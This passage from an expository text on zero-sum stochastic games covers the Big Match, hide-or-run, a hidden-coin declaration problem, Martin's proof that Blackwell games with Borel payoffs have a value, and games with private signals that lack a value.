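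To build a hyperoptimal strategy from a stalling one, the minimiser secretly tosses a coin to choose between the stalling strategy and another optimal stationary strategy, against which every non-critical action gives the maximiser strictly less than v. Both strategies are optimal, so the maximiser can average v against the mixture only by receiving v against each. To receive v against the second strategy, he must use only critical actions, but then the game never ends against the stalling strategy and he receives 0.

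The same idea works with a separate coin for each state in games with several states, provided no payment is negative. The minimiser then has a hyperoptimal strategy unless the maximiser can use critical actions to force the game, with probability 1, to end or to reach a state of value 0. He must be able to do this against every minimiser strategy that is optimal in each one-stage game. The question is open for games with several states and payments of both signs.

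Asadi and colleagues also study how hard it is to decide whether a player can do strictly better than a given threshold against every opponent. The decision takes polynomial time in absorbing games. In the class with several states, it takes at most polynomial space and is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers exceeds a given integer.

### A hidden coin

The limit strategy can also be worthless when there is no opponent. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, each equally likely. A player may toss it as often as he likes and then declare, once, which kind it is. He receives 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong or never declares. The game has finitely many states, actions and signals, but the player does not see the state.

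If he tosses the coin once and declares the side that came up to be the more likely one, he is right with probability 2/3. A second toss does not help, because it either matches the first or leaves him with no evidence. After three tosses, the majority is right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74, and after five with probability 64/81, or about 0.79. This probability tends to 1 as the number of tosses grows.

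He can do better by letting the number of tosses depend on the results. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If he tosses until one side leads by k, the odds are 2ᵏ to 1 in favour of that side, so he is right with probability 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + 1).

| Lead required | Probability of being right | Average number of tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3.6 |
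| 3 | 8/9 | 7 |
| 10 | 1024/1025 | 29.9 |
| limit | 0 | he never stops tossing |

At any fixed history, the lead is a fixed number, so the player tosses again under every strategy with a larger k. Under the limit strategy, the player therefore always tosses and earns 0.

No strategy earns 1. If the player ever declares, he does so with positive probability after some finite sequence of tosses. Both kinds of coin can produce that sequence, so he may be wrong. If he never declares, he receives 0.

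If he could see which coin he had, he would declare it. More generally, when there are finitely many states and actions, a single player who sees the state always has an optimal strategy for reaching a target. This follows from a theorem Blackwell proved in 1962. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* derives the theorem as follows. The player has only finitely many pure stationary strategies, and the discounted payoff of each is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, the weight of the first stage. Two different functions of this kind agree at only finitely many values of λ, so one strategy f is optimal for every sufficiently small λ.

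To apply this to reachability, we give the player a payoff of 1 at every stage once he has reached the target. For any fixed strategy, the discounted payoff then tends to the probability of reaching the target as λ tends to 0. Since f does at least as well as any other strategy for every small λ, it also reaches the target with at least as high a probability. Here the decisive step cannot move to later and later stages as the player becomes more patient, because he can use the same strategy f for every small λ.

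We could treat the current lead in the coin problem as a visible state, but it can take infinitely many values. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* notes that with countably many states, even a single player who sees everything may have no optimal strategy for reaching a target.

Nearly optimal strategies are still useful to a player who does not know how long the game will last. As Gimbert and colleagues recall, every one-player game with a partly hidden state and finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. This means that for every ε > 0, a single strategy is within ε of the limit value in all sufficiently long games. In the coin problem, if a correct declaration earns 1 at every later stage, waiting for a lead of 10 before declaring gives an average reward above 0.99 in every sufficiently long game.

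### The Big Match

Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. At each stage the minimiser chooses Left or Right, and the maximiser decides whether to continue or stop. Each player sees what the other did. Once the maximiser stops, the reward of that stage repeats for ever.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Continue | 1 stage at 0 | 1 stage at 1 |

The payoff is the long-run average reward. The maximiser wants to stop when the minimiser plays Left, but if he stops on Right, he gets nothing from then on. The minimiser can hold the payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. If the maximiser stops, he is equally likely to receive 1 or 0 for ever, and if he never stops, his average reward tends to 1/2. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that the maximiser can guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as he likes, so 1/2 is the value.

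A natural approach is to solve the discounted game and then let the players become more patient. Suppose the maximiser stops with probability p at every stage. His discounted payoff is

- p/(p + λ(1 − p)) if the minimiser always plays Left;
- λ(1 − p)/(p + λ(1 − p)) if the minimiser always plays Right.

These are equal when p = λ(1 − p), so p = λ/(1 + λ), and both are then 1/2. The payoff is also 1/2 against every other strategy of the minimiser. To check this, suppose the rest of the game is worth 1/2. If the minimiser plays Left now, the maximiser's expected payoff is

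λ/(1 + λ) + [1/(1 + λ)] × (1 − λ)/2 = 1/2,

and if he plays Right, it is

[1/(1 + λ)] × [λ + (1 − λ)/2] = 1/2.

So the discounted game has value 1/2 for every λ. According to *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games*, this strategy is the maximiser's only optimal stationary strategy.

As λ tends to 0, the probability of stopping at each stage tends to 0, so the limit strategy never stops. If the minimiser always plays Left, the maximiser receives 0 at every stage, so the limit strategy guarantees nothing. For λ > 0, he stops on average at stage 1 + 1/λ, which is 101 for λ = 0.01 and 10,001 for λ = 0.0001. Against a minimiser who always plays Left, he receives 0 per stage until he stops and 1 per stage afterwards. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* calculates that, for small λ, by the time a fraction t of the total weight of the stages has passed, he has stopped with probability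 close to t and has collected about t²/2. At the halfway point he has collected about 1/8 of the maximum payoff, whereas receiving the value at every stage would have given him 1/4.

The discounted strategies are also worthless when the payoff is the long-run average. If the minimiser always plays Right, a maximiser who stops with the same positive probability at every stage is certain to stop eventually and then receive 0 forever. The limit strategy would earn 1 against this opponent. If the minimiser always plays Left, the discounted strategies earn 1 in the long run and the limit strategy earns 0.

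Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002) show in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games* that making the stopping probability depend on the stage does not help. If the maximiser looks only at the stage number, the minimiser's play has no effect on when he stops, so for any ε > 0 there is a stage N after which he stops with probability at most ε. The minimiser can play Right up to stage N and Left from then on. If the maximiser stops by stage N, he receives 0 for ever, and if he never stops, his long-run average is 0. He can earn 1 only by stopping after stage N, so his expected payoff is at most ε.

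The minimiser has to change his behaviour during the game to exploit such a strategy. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) finds that if he must use the same mixed action at every stage, the maximiser has an optimal strategy. For example, the maximiser can stop at the first stage with probability 1/2 and otherwise never stop. If the minimiser plays Left with probability y at every stage, this earns y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2. If the minimiser can change his behaviour, he can reduce the payoff to 0 by playing Right at the first stage and Left at every later stage.

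### Watching the opponent

The strategies of Blackwell and Ferguson use the minimiser's past choices. Let m be the number of times he has played Right minus the number of times he has played Left, and let N be a fixed positive integer. While the game is still going, the maximiser stops with probability

1/(m + N + 1)².

The maximiser rarely risks stopping if the minimiser has mostly played Right, because the maximiser has been earning well. If the minimiser has mostly played Left, the maximiser has earned little and is more likely to stop, which makes playing Left dangerous for the minimiser. Once the minimiser has played Left N more times than Right, the maximiser is certain to stop at the next stage.

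*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* proves that this strategy guarantees N/(2(N + 1)) in the long run. The proof uses a score after each stage, which is 1 if the maximiser has stopped on Left, 0 if he has stopped on Right and 1/2 if he has not yet stopped. We first show that the expected score is at least N/(2(N + 1)) after any number of stages, for every N and every sequence of choices by the minimiser.

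The proof is by induction on the number of stages. Before the first stage the score is 1/2, which is high enough. At the first stage the maximiser stops with probability 1/(N + 1)², so he continues with probability N(N + 2)/(N + 1)². If the minimiser plays Left and the game continues, the maximiser is in the same situation as at the start of the game with N − 1 in place of N. By induction, the expected score is at least

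1/(N + 1)² + [N(N + 2)/(N + 1)²] × (N − 1)/(2N) = N/(2(N + 1)).

If the minimiser plays Right, N + 1 takes the place of N, and the expected score is at least

[N(N + 2)/(N + 1)²] × (N + 1)/(2(N + 2)) = N/(2(N + 1)).

The bound is the same in both cases, which explains the squares in the stopping rule. (If N falls to 0, the maximiser stops for certain, and the bound is 0.)

It remains to compare the score with the actual rewards. Once the maximiser has stopped, they are equal. Before he stops, the score is 1/2 at each stage, while the reward is 1 for Right and 0 for Left. Left can never lead by more than N, so the total reward before stopping falls short of the total score by at most N/2. Over T stages, the expected average reward is therefore at least

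N/(2(N + 1)) − N/(2T).

With N = 49, the first term is 0.49, and in a game of 2,450 stages or more the average is at least 0.48. The maximiser can bring his guarantee as close to 1/2 as he likes by choosing N large enough.

But as N grows, the probability of stopping tends to 0 at every fixed history, so the limit strategy is once again never to stop. Against a minimiser who always plays Left, the strategy with N = 49 is certain to stop by stage 50 and earn 1 from then on, though the game is still going after 40 stages with probability 0.93. A larger N delays the stop further, and the limit strategy earns 0 against this opponent.

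The maximiser has no optimal strategy. A strategy that never stops earns 0 if the minimiser always plays Left. For any other strategy, let h be a shortest history after which it stops with positive probability, and call that probability p. Suppose the minimiser chooses between Left and Right by tossing a fair coin at every stage, except after h, when he plays Right. The coin tosses produce h with positive probability. The maximiser's expected payoff is (1 − p)/2 after h and 1/2 after every other history of the same length, so he earns less than 1/2 overall.

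Nearly optimal play in the Big Match therefore requires some record of the past. A strategy that uses only the stage number, or only a finite memory, cannot guarantee more than the lowest reward, and *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* calls such strategies worthless. The paper also settles a long-open problem by proving that a strategy that uses both can be ε-optimal. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy counts Lefts and Rights, so the number of memory states it needs grows in proportion to the number of stages.

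*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) reports that earlier work reduced the memory needed up to stage n to a power of log n. Those strategies apply only to the Big Match and other games with a single non-absorbing state, and they require the player to keep his memory private. The 2025 paper constructs nearly optimal strategies that need a number of memory states proportional to log n and work even if the opponent can see the memory.

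### A worthless limit in a game with an optimal strategy

A sequence of nearly optimal strategies can have a worthless limit even when an optimal strategy exists. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze give an example with long-run average payoffs. At each stage the maximiser waits or tests while the minimiser plays Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Test | 0 | 1 for ever |

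If the maximiser tests while the minimiser plays Right, he receives 1 forever. After any other pair of actions, the game continues. The maximiser guarantees 1 − ε by testing with probability ε at every stage. If the minimiser keeps returning to Right, the maximiser is certain to test against Right eventually, and if the minimiser plays Left from some stage on, this gives the maximiser an average of 1 − ε. The value is therefore 1. As ε tends to 0, these strategies converge to never testing, which earns 0 against a minimiser who always plays Right.

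But the maximiser can guarantee 1 by testing with probability 1/n at stage n. If the sum of 1/n over the stages at which the minimiser plays Right is infinite, a test is certain to coincide with Right at some point, and the maximiser then receives 1 forever. If the sum is finite, those stages make up a vanishing share of the game. Tests also become rare, so the average reward tends to 1 even if no test ever coincides with Right.

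We can also reach this optimal strategy as a limit. Let the k-th strategy test with probability 1/n at each stage n up to k, and with probability 1/k from then on. It guarantees 1 − 1/k, as does the stationary strategy that tests with probability 1/k at every stage. But as k grows, the first sequence converges to the optimal strategy, while the stationary strategies converge to one that guarantees nothing.

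In the Big Match, no sequence of nearly optimal strategies has an optimal limit, because the maximiser has no optimal strategy. This follows from a general result of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze. In a game with finitely many visible states and actions and long-run average payoffs, a player who has an optimal strategy also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the state and the stage number, and has an ε-optimal stationary strategy for every ε > 0. The maximiser in the Big Match has no ε-optimal stationary strategy for any ε below 1/2. Having ε-optimal stationary strategies does not guarantee an optimal strategy, however. The runner in hide-or-run has an ε-optimal stationary strategy for every ε > 0 but no optimal strategy.

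## Payoffs with no continuity: Martin's reduction to perfect information

Hide-or-run and the Big Match both have a value, although the payoff can drop suddenly at the limit and the maximiser has no optimal strategy. Finding nearly optimal strategies took some ingenuity in both games. Martin (1998), in *The determinacy of Blackwell games*, proved that a game with simultaneous moves has a value, and therefore nearly optimal strategies, whenever both players choose from finite sets and the payoff is bounded and Borel. Maitra and Sudderth, in *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, give the proof for stochastic games with countably many states.

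The theorem does not require the payoff to be continuous. It proves that the game has a value and that there are strategies that come as close to it as one likes, which are both assumptions of the limit argument, but it does not prove that optimal strategies exist.

### Borel payoffs

Some sets of plays, such as "the play is in state 3 at stage 10", are settled by a fixed stage. The Borel sets are all the sets we can build from these by taking complements and countable unions, as many times as we like. We can also take countable intersections, because an intersection is the complement of a union of complements.

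The plays that visit a target at least k times form an open set, since any such play meets the condition by some finite stage. The plays that visit it infinitely often are the intersection of these open sets over all k ≥ 1, so they form a G-delta set, which is a countable intersection of open sets. A countable union of G-delta sets is called a G-delta-sigma set. If there are countably many states, the plays that visit at least one state infinitely often form such a set.

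A payoff is Borel if, for every number c, the plays with payoff above c form a Borel set. The limsup of the average reward exceeds c exactly when, for some positive integer k, the running average is above c + 1/k infinitely often. The plays that satisfy this condition form a G-delta-sigma set, so the payoff of the Big Match is Borel.

### Borel determinacy

Martin's proof relies on a theorem about games without chance in which two players take turns and see everything. One player wins if the play belongs to a given set W, and the other wins if it does not. The game is determined if one of them has a winning strategy, which is a non-random rule for choosing moves that wins against every possible reply.

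In an example from Maitra and Sudderth, two players take turns choosing the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wins if the number is rational. Rational numbers have only countably many binary expansions, so the second player can list them all. At his n-th turn, he chooses the digit that differs from the one in the same place in the n-th expansion. The resulting number is not on the list, so he wins. By Martin's Borel determinacy theorem of 1975, for every Borel set W, one of the players can force a win, even if the sets of moves are uncountable.

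Manthe (2025) explains the short proof for closed sets in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*. Suppose the second player has no winning strategy. Then the first player can always move so that the second player still has none, because otherwise the second player would have had one already. If W is closed, every play outside W reaches a finite stage after which any strategy wins for the second player. The first player's moves avoid every such stage, so the play stays in W and he wins.

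For other Borel sets, Martin replaces the game with a larger one that has the same winner but ends sooner. If W is closed, the first player makes his opening move and lists the moves he will allow himself at every later position. The second player then either names a finite sequence of moves, compatible with that list, after which he has won, or submits a list of his own with which he is sure to lose. Both players must keep to what they have announced, so the winner is known after two moves. Repeating the construction deals with complements and countable unions.

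Each repetition enlarges the set of possible moves, because a move now includes a whole list of later moves. The construction turns a set of size κ into one of size 2^κ, and complicated Borel sets require very many repetitions. Before Martin found his proof, Harvey Friedman had shown that any proof would need much more of standard set theory than most theorems do. Manthe has checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean in about 5,000 lines of code. Before that, nobody had formalised determinacy for any class of sets beyond the closed ones.

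### The auxiliary game

Now take a game with simultaneous moves and rescale its payoff f to lie between 0 and 1. For each number v between 0 and 1, Martin's method defines a game of perfect information, G(v). We can call its players the proposer, who acts for the maximiser, and the chooser, who acts for the minimiser. The current number is v at first, and each round has two steps:

- The proposer assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible outcome of the next stage, where an outcome consists of both actions and the new state. If we treat these numbers as payoffs, they define a one-stage game with simultaneous moves. The value of that game must be at least the current number.
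- The chooser picks one outcome, and its number becomes the current number.

The chooser's picks form a play of the original game. The proposer wins if the payoff f of this play is at least the lower limit of the current numbers.

The current number is a claim about how much the rest of the game is worth to the maximiser. The proposer wants it low, because the payoff then has a lower number to reach, but the condition on the one-stage value keeps it from falling too fast. The chooser picks everything else, including the maximiser's action and the new state, so G(v) involves no randomness. The one-stage values already account for the lotteries.

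Suppose the players match coins once, and the maximiser receives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. In G(1/2), the proposer can assign 1 to both matches and 0 to both mismatches, because that one-stage game has value 1/2. Whichever outcome the chooser picks, the payoff equals the current number, and the proposer can keep that number unchanged from then on.

In G(0.6), the proposer has to assign a positive number to at least one mismatch, and the chooser picks it. In every later round, some outcome must have a number at least as high as the current one. The chooser wins by always picking such an outcome, because this keeps the numbers from falling to 0, while the payoff is 0.

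The proposer wins G(0) by assigning 0 to everything, and a strategy that wins G(v) also wins for every smaller v. Let v* be the supremum of the v for which the proposer has a winning strategy. The winning condition of G(v) is Borel, because f is Borel and each current number depends on only finitely many moves, so by Borel determinacy the chooser has a winning strategy in G(v) for every v above v*. Without that theorem, there might be a range of v for which neither player could force a win.

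Two lemmas show that v* is the value of the original game.

### If the proposer can win

If the proposer has a winning strategy in G(v), the maximiser can use it to calculate his own moves. After each stage of the real game, he treats the outcome as the chooser's latest pick and looks up the proposer's next proposal. He then plays an optimal mixed action in the one-stage game that this proposal defines.

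Let Yₙ be the current number after n stages, with Y₀ = v. The one-stage game has value at least Yₙ, so whatever the minimiser does,

E(Yₙ₊₁ given the first n stages) ≥ Yₙ.

A process with this property is called a submartingale. Every bounded submartingale converges with probability 1, and the expected value of its limit is at least its starting value, here v. The proposer's strategy wins against every sequence of picks, so the payoff on every play is at least the lower limit of the numbers. The expected payoff is therefore at least v.

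This strategy guarantees v exactly, without any error. Since the proposer wins for every v below v*, the maxmin is at least v*.

### If the chooser can win

Now suppose the chooser has a winning strategy in G(v), and let δ > 0. We want a strategy for the minimiser that keeps the expected payoff to at most v + δ. The chooser's strategy only specifies replies to proposals, and the real game has no proposer, so the minimiser has to invent the proposals himself.

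For each outcome x, consider all the legal first proposals to which the chooser would reply by picking x. Let ψ(x) be the infimum of the numbers that these proposals assign to x. If the chooser would never pick x, let ψ(x) = 1.

The one-stage game with payoffs ψ has a value of at most v. Suppose instead that its value were v + ε for some ε > 0. The proposer could then lower every ψ(x) by ε, or to 0 if that would make it negative. The resulting game has value at least v, so this is a legal proposal, and the chooser replies with some outcome x. If the number at x is 0, the proposer can win by assigning 0 to everything from then on, which contradicts the assumption that the chooser's strategy wins. Otherwise the number at x is ψ(x) − ε, which contradicts the definition of ψ, because the chooser never picks x when its number is below ψ(x).

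The minimiser can therefore keep the expected value of ψ(x) to at most v by playing an optimal mixed action in this one-stage game. Once he learns the outcome x, he needs a proposal that would have led the chooser to pick x, so that he can continue the imaginary game. The infimum ψ(x) may not be attained, so he takes a proposal that assigns at most ψ(x) + δ/2 to x.

At the next stage he does the same with an allowance of δ/4, then δ/8, and so on. The expected current number rises by at most δ/2ⁿ at the n-th stage, so it never exceeds v + δ. By Fatou's lemma, the expected lower limit of the numbers is also at most v + δ.

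On every play that can arise from the chooser's strategy, the payoff is below this lower limit, because the chooser wins. If the real game produces an outcome that the chooser would never have picked, the current number is 1 from then on, and the payoff cannot exceed 1. The expected payoff is therefore at most v + δ. Since v can be arbitrarily close to v*, the minmax is at most v*, and v* is the value.

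Both lemmas use the finiteness of the action sets only to solve the one-stage games. If one player has countably many actions and the other finitely many, each one-stage game still has a value, although the player with infinitely many actions may have only nearly optimal mixed actions. Further allowances of δ/2, δ/4 and so on cover the resulting shortfalls, so the original game still has a value. When both players have infinitely many actions, a one-stage game may have no value, as in the contest to name the larger integer.

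### Hide-or-run, number by number

In hide-or-run, the proposer acts for the runner, who wants to get home without being hit by the thrower's only snowball. The outcomes "hide, throw" and "run, wait" are worth 1 to the runner, and "run, throw" is worth 0, so the proposer can assign them these numbers. After "hide, wait" the game goes on. If the proposer assigns w to this outcome, the one-stage game has value 1/(2 − w). This value is at least v only if w is at least 2 − 1/v, or 0 if v is below 1/2.

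From v = 9/10, the smallest permitted w is 2 − 10/9 = 8/9. From 8/9 it is 7/8, and so on.

| Round | Current number | Number for "hide, wait" | Chance of running if still hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 and later | 0 | 0 | any |

If the chooser picks "hide, wait" forever, the payoff is 0 and the number has also fallen to 0, so the proposer wins. If the chooser ever picks another outcome, the payoff is at least the number assigned to it, so the proposer also wins.

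The last column gives the runner's optimal mixed action in each one-stage game. He runs in round 1 with probability 1/10, in round 2 with probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10, and likewise in each round up to round 9. Suppose he hides forever after that, so that with probability 1/10 he never runs. If the thrower throws in one of the nine rounds, he hits the runner with probability 1/10. If the thrower never throws, the runner fails to run with the same probability. The runner therefore guarantees 9/10, and his strategy is the same as the optimal one for a game of nine rounds.

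Vervoort describes the same game with the moves "stop" and "continue", and guarantees 1 − 1/n by stopping in a round chosen uniformly from the first n. For n = 10, the last option is to stop in round 10 instead of never stopping, and the guarantee is again 9/10.

Let u = 1/(1 − v). Replacing v by 2 − 1/v lowers u by 1. If v starts at 0.9, u starts at 10 and v reaches 0 after 9 rounds. If v starts at 0.999, u starts at 1,000 and v reaches 0 after 999 rounds. For every v below 1, u is finite, so the proposer wins.

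At v = 1 the formula gives 2 − 1/1 = 1, so the number never falls, and the proposer cannot avoid this by choosing different numbers. No number exceeds 1, so a one-stage game can have value 1 only if one of the runner's actions has the number 1 against both of the thrower's actions. If that action is hiding, the chooser picks "hide, wait". If it is running, the chooser picks "run, throw", which ends the real game with payoff 0, and then keeps the number at 1. In both cases the number stays at 1 forever while the payoff is 0, so the chooser wins G(1).

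### Who wins at the value

If the proposer can win G(v*), the maximiser has an optimal strategy, because the first lemma involves no error. The proposer can win G(v*) whenever the payoff is upper semicontinuous, by assigning to each outcome the value of the game from that point on. This wins because the payoff of every play is at least the upper limit of the values along it.

For other payoffs, Borel determinacy implies only that one of the two players can win G(v*), not which one. In hide-or-run, the chooser can win it. The theorem gives the runner strategies that guarantee 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but none that guarantees 1.

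The chooser can win at the value even when the maximiser has an optimal strategy. In the earlier game where the maximiser wins if he matches coins infinitely often, he can guarantee 1 by tossing his coin at every stage. But in G(1), the proposer has to assign 1 to both outcomes of heads or to both outcomes of tails. The chooser can then pick the mismatch in every round, so the number stays at 1 but the payoff is 0, and the proposer loses.

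For v below 1 the proposer wins this game. Let d = 1 − v. The proposer can assign 1 − d/2 to a match and 1 − 3d/2 to a mismatch (or 0, if that is negative), and repeat this in every round with the current value of d. If the chooser picks only mismatches from some round on, d grows by half each time until the assigned number reaches 0, where it stays. Otherwise the play contains infinitely many matches and pays 1. In each of these one-stage games, it is optimal for the maximiser to toss his coin. This gives the same strategy for every v below 1, and it guarantees 1. The proposer still loses G(1), because the chooser can exploit a single unlucky sequence of tosses even if its probability is 0.

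Nor does a win for the chooser at the value give the minimiser an optimal strategy. Suppose chance decides with equal probability which of two games to play:

- the endless coin matching just described, which has value 1;
- hide-or-run with the roles exchanged, so that the runner is the minimiser and pays 0 if he gets home dry and 1 otherwise. Its value is 0, which the runner can approach but not attain.

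The whole game has value 1/2, which the minimiser cannot attain, yet the chooser wins G(1/2). The proposer must assign a number a to coin matching and a number b to hide-or-run, with an average of at least 1/2. If b is positive, it exceeds the value of hide-or-run, so the chooser picks that game and wins. If b is 0, then a is 1, and the chooser picks coin matching and wins.

This example also shows why the second lemma needs its allowances. The chooser picks hide-or-run for any positive b, but not for b = 0. The infimum ψ is therefore 0, and no proposal attains it. The minimiser has to continue from some positive b, and the expected payoff he can guarantee is above 1/2.

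Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) ask whether, in turn-based games with countably many states, it is always true that either the maximiser can make the probability of an event at least c or the minimiser can keep it below c. They call this property strong determinacy, and they call having a value weak determinacy. The analogue of strong determinacy for expected payoffs fails in hide-or-run with the explosive snowball, where the runner has no optimal strategy and the thrower has no hyperoptimal one. The chooser wins G(1/2) in this game too, but this gives the thrower only a bound of 1/2 + δ.

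### Earlier cases and approximations

David Blackwell introduced games with simultaneous moves and general winning conditions in 1969, and proved that they have a value when the winning condition is a G-delta set. His calculation of the value uses the countable ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. Blackwell thought this was probably necessary, because the value is not a Borel function of the winning set under a natural way of describing such sets. He conjectured that every Borel game has a value. Vervoort proved the next case, G-delta-sigma sets, only in 1996.

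Vervoort enlarges the maximiser's winning set. He shows that one can enlarge any G-delta set to an open set without raising the maxmin by more than an arbitrarily small amount, even if the winning set also contains other plays. A G-delta-sigma set is a union of G-delta sets D₁, D₂, D₃, …, so he enlarges them one after the other, with errors that add up to at most ε. The resulting winning set is open, so the enlarged game has a value, which is at most ε above the original maxmin. The original minmax is at most this value, so it is also within ε of the original maxmin. Vervoort points out that this proof does not produce an ε-optimal strategy.

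He also conjectured that every Borel winning set has such an open enlargement. This follows from the later result that every Borel condition contains closed conditions of nearly the same value. We apply that result to the minimiser's winning condition and take the complement of the closed set. According to *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (2009), which extends determinacy to games where players learn of each other's actions late, Maitra, Purves and Sudderth had already shown that the value on a compact subset can approximate the lower value.

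The auxiliary game leads to another approximation. Suppose every finite history is assigned a number, and the payoff of a play is the lower limit of the numbers along it. Maitra and Sudderth show that for every bounded Borel payoff f and every ε > 0, some payoff of this kind never exceeds f and has a value within ε of f's. The current numbers in a winning strategy for the proposer in G(v), with v just below the value, give such a payoff. Exchanging the players' roles gives an approximation of f from above, with payoffs that are upper limits of such numbers.

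Maitra and Sudderth had earlier found a procedure that calculates the value when the payoff is an upper limit. Martin's proof provides no such procedure for general Borel payoffs. It defines the value as the point at which the winner of G(v) changes, and Borel determinacy provides no way to find the winner.

*Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* uses a generalisation of the same technique to prove that players have strategies that are nearly optimal after every history.

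### Uncountable state spaces

If the state can be any real number, a strategy has to be measurable. Otherwise its expected payoff may not exist, as happened with the limit strategy based on binary digits.

Maitra and Sudderth explain why this blocks Martin's proof. The maximiser's strategy in the real game comes from a winning strategy in G(v). Borel determinacy guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but not that its proposals vary measurably with the state. They did not know whether measurable winning strategies always exist in a Borel setting. They also left open whether the theorem extends to uncountable Borel sets of states and actions under suitable compactness and continuity conditions.

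The extension does hold for one large class of payoffs. Maitra and Sudderth (1993), in *Borel Stochastic Games with Lim Sup Payoff*, proved that games with Borel sets of states and actions have a value when the payoff is an upper limit. They calculate the value by applying an operator repeatedly, through infinite ordinals, instead of using winning strategies in an auxiliary game. The value is an upper analytic function of the initial state, which is weaker than being Borel but enough for it to have an expected value.

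Another way around the problem is to require only that probabilities add up over finitely many events at a time. Every strategy then has an expected payoff, and Maitra and Sudderth report that the theorem holds for arbitrary sets of states and actions, with almost the same proof. However, expected values can then depend on the order in which one averages over the two players' choices.

*Measurability of the value of a parametrized game* (2016) uses descriptive set theory, the study of definable sets of real numbers, to examine when the value of a zero-sum game is a measurable function of a parameter in its payoff. Even if the payoffs depend on the parameter in a Borel way, the set of parameters for which a given player wins a perfect-information game need not be Borel. These results concern who wins and the value of the game, but they do not provide the measurable winning strategies that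 Martin's proof would need.

### Beyond Borel payoffs

The axiom of choice implies that some games are not determined, even if each player only ever chooses between 0 and 1. Set theorists also study what follows if they replace that axiom with the axiom of determinacy, which states that every perfect-information game with integer moves is determined. Vervoort proposed a counterpart for games with simultaneous moves, which states that they all have a value, whether or not the payoff is Borel. He proved that this axiom implies every set of real numbers is measurable, so it too contradicts the axiom of choice.

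Martin's reduction derives the value of a game with simultaneous moves from the determinacy of perfect-information games with payoffs of about the same complexity. He conjectured that the converse also holds, which would make the two axioms equivalent. The obstacle, as Vervoort explains, is that a perfect-information game requires a winning strategy that does not randomise. A mixed strategy may win with probability 1 against every opponent, but each opponent may defeat a set of the pure strategies in the mixture that has probability 0. Since there are uncountably many opponents, together they might defeat every pure strategy.

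Ikegami and Woodin (2025) report in *The Axiom of Real Determinacy and the Axiom of Real Blackwell Determinacy* that the conjecture is still open. Martin, Itay Neeman and Vervoort had shown that if either of the two axioms leads to a contradiction, so does the other. For games in which each move is a real number instead of an integer, Ikegami and Woodin prove that the corresponding axioms are equivalent, assuming dependent choice, a weak form of the axiom of choice that allows an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before. It is unknown whether the equivalence holds without that assumption.

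## Private signals: games without a value, and reductions to shared information

Martin's theorem applies when, after each stage, both players learn everything that happened. With private signals, a game with a fixed number of stages or a discounted payoff still has a value and optimal strategies. A game that pays the largest stage reward also has a value. With other Borel payoffs, a game may have no value, even if it has only finitely many states, actions and signals.

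### Two players in the dark

Gimbert and colleagues describe a game, due to Eran Shmaya, in which neither player sees the state, the rewards or the other's actions. At each stage, each player either waits or quits, and the reward is 0 as long as both wait.

- If both quit at the same stage, the reward is 0 for ever.
- If only the maximiser quits, chance tosses a fair coin. On heads, he receives 1 at every stage from then on. On tails, the reward stays at 0 unless the minimiser quits later, in which case the maximiser pays 2 at every stage from then on.
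- If only the minimiser quits, the same rules apply with the roles exchanged.

The payoff is the long-run average reward. Since the players learn nothing, each can only choose, perhaps at random, when to quit. If the maximiser quits and the minimiser quits later, the expected payoff is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2. If the maximiser quits and the minimiser never does, it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

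| | Minimiser quits at stage n | Minimiser never quits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser quits at stage m | 1/2 if m > n, 0 if m = n, −1/2 if m < n | 1/2 |
| Maximiser never quits | −1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the maximiser draws his quitting stage from some probability distribution, which may include never quitting. For any ε > 0, there is a stage N such that he quits at stage N or later with probability at most ε. If the minimiser quits at stage N, the payoff is −1/2 whenever the maximiser has already quit or never will. The expected payoff is therefore at most −1/2 + ε. The maximiser never gets less than −1/2, so the maxmin is −1/2. By symmetry, the minmax is 1/2.

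This is the contest to name the larger integer, played with two actions per stage. Counting "never" as a quitting date makes the set of dates compact, but the payoff is discontinuous there. If the minimiser quits at stage 5, the maximiser gets 1/2 by quitting at any later stage but −1/2 by never quitting.

If the players could see each other's actions, the value would be 0. Each could wait until the other quit and then quit too, so whoever quit first would lose 1/2 on average.

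Giving one player full information does not always restore the value. In a variant by Gimbert and colleagues, the minimiser sees everything and the maximiser sees nothing, and a maximiser who quits first loses 1/2 at every stage from then on. The maxmin is still −1/2, because the minimiser can again quit so late that the maximiser is unlikely to quit after him. The minimiser's best strategy is to quit at the first stage with probability 1/3 and otherwise never quit, which limits the payoff to the minmax of −1/6.

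### The Big Match without signals

The Big Match also no longer has a value if the maximiser cannot see whether the minimiser plays Left or Right. He can then base his decision to stop only on the stage number. As we have seen, such a strategy guarantees nothing against a minimiser who plays Right for long enough and then Left, so the maxmin is 0.

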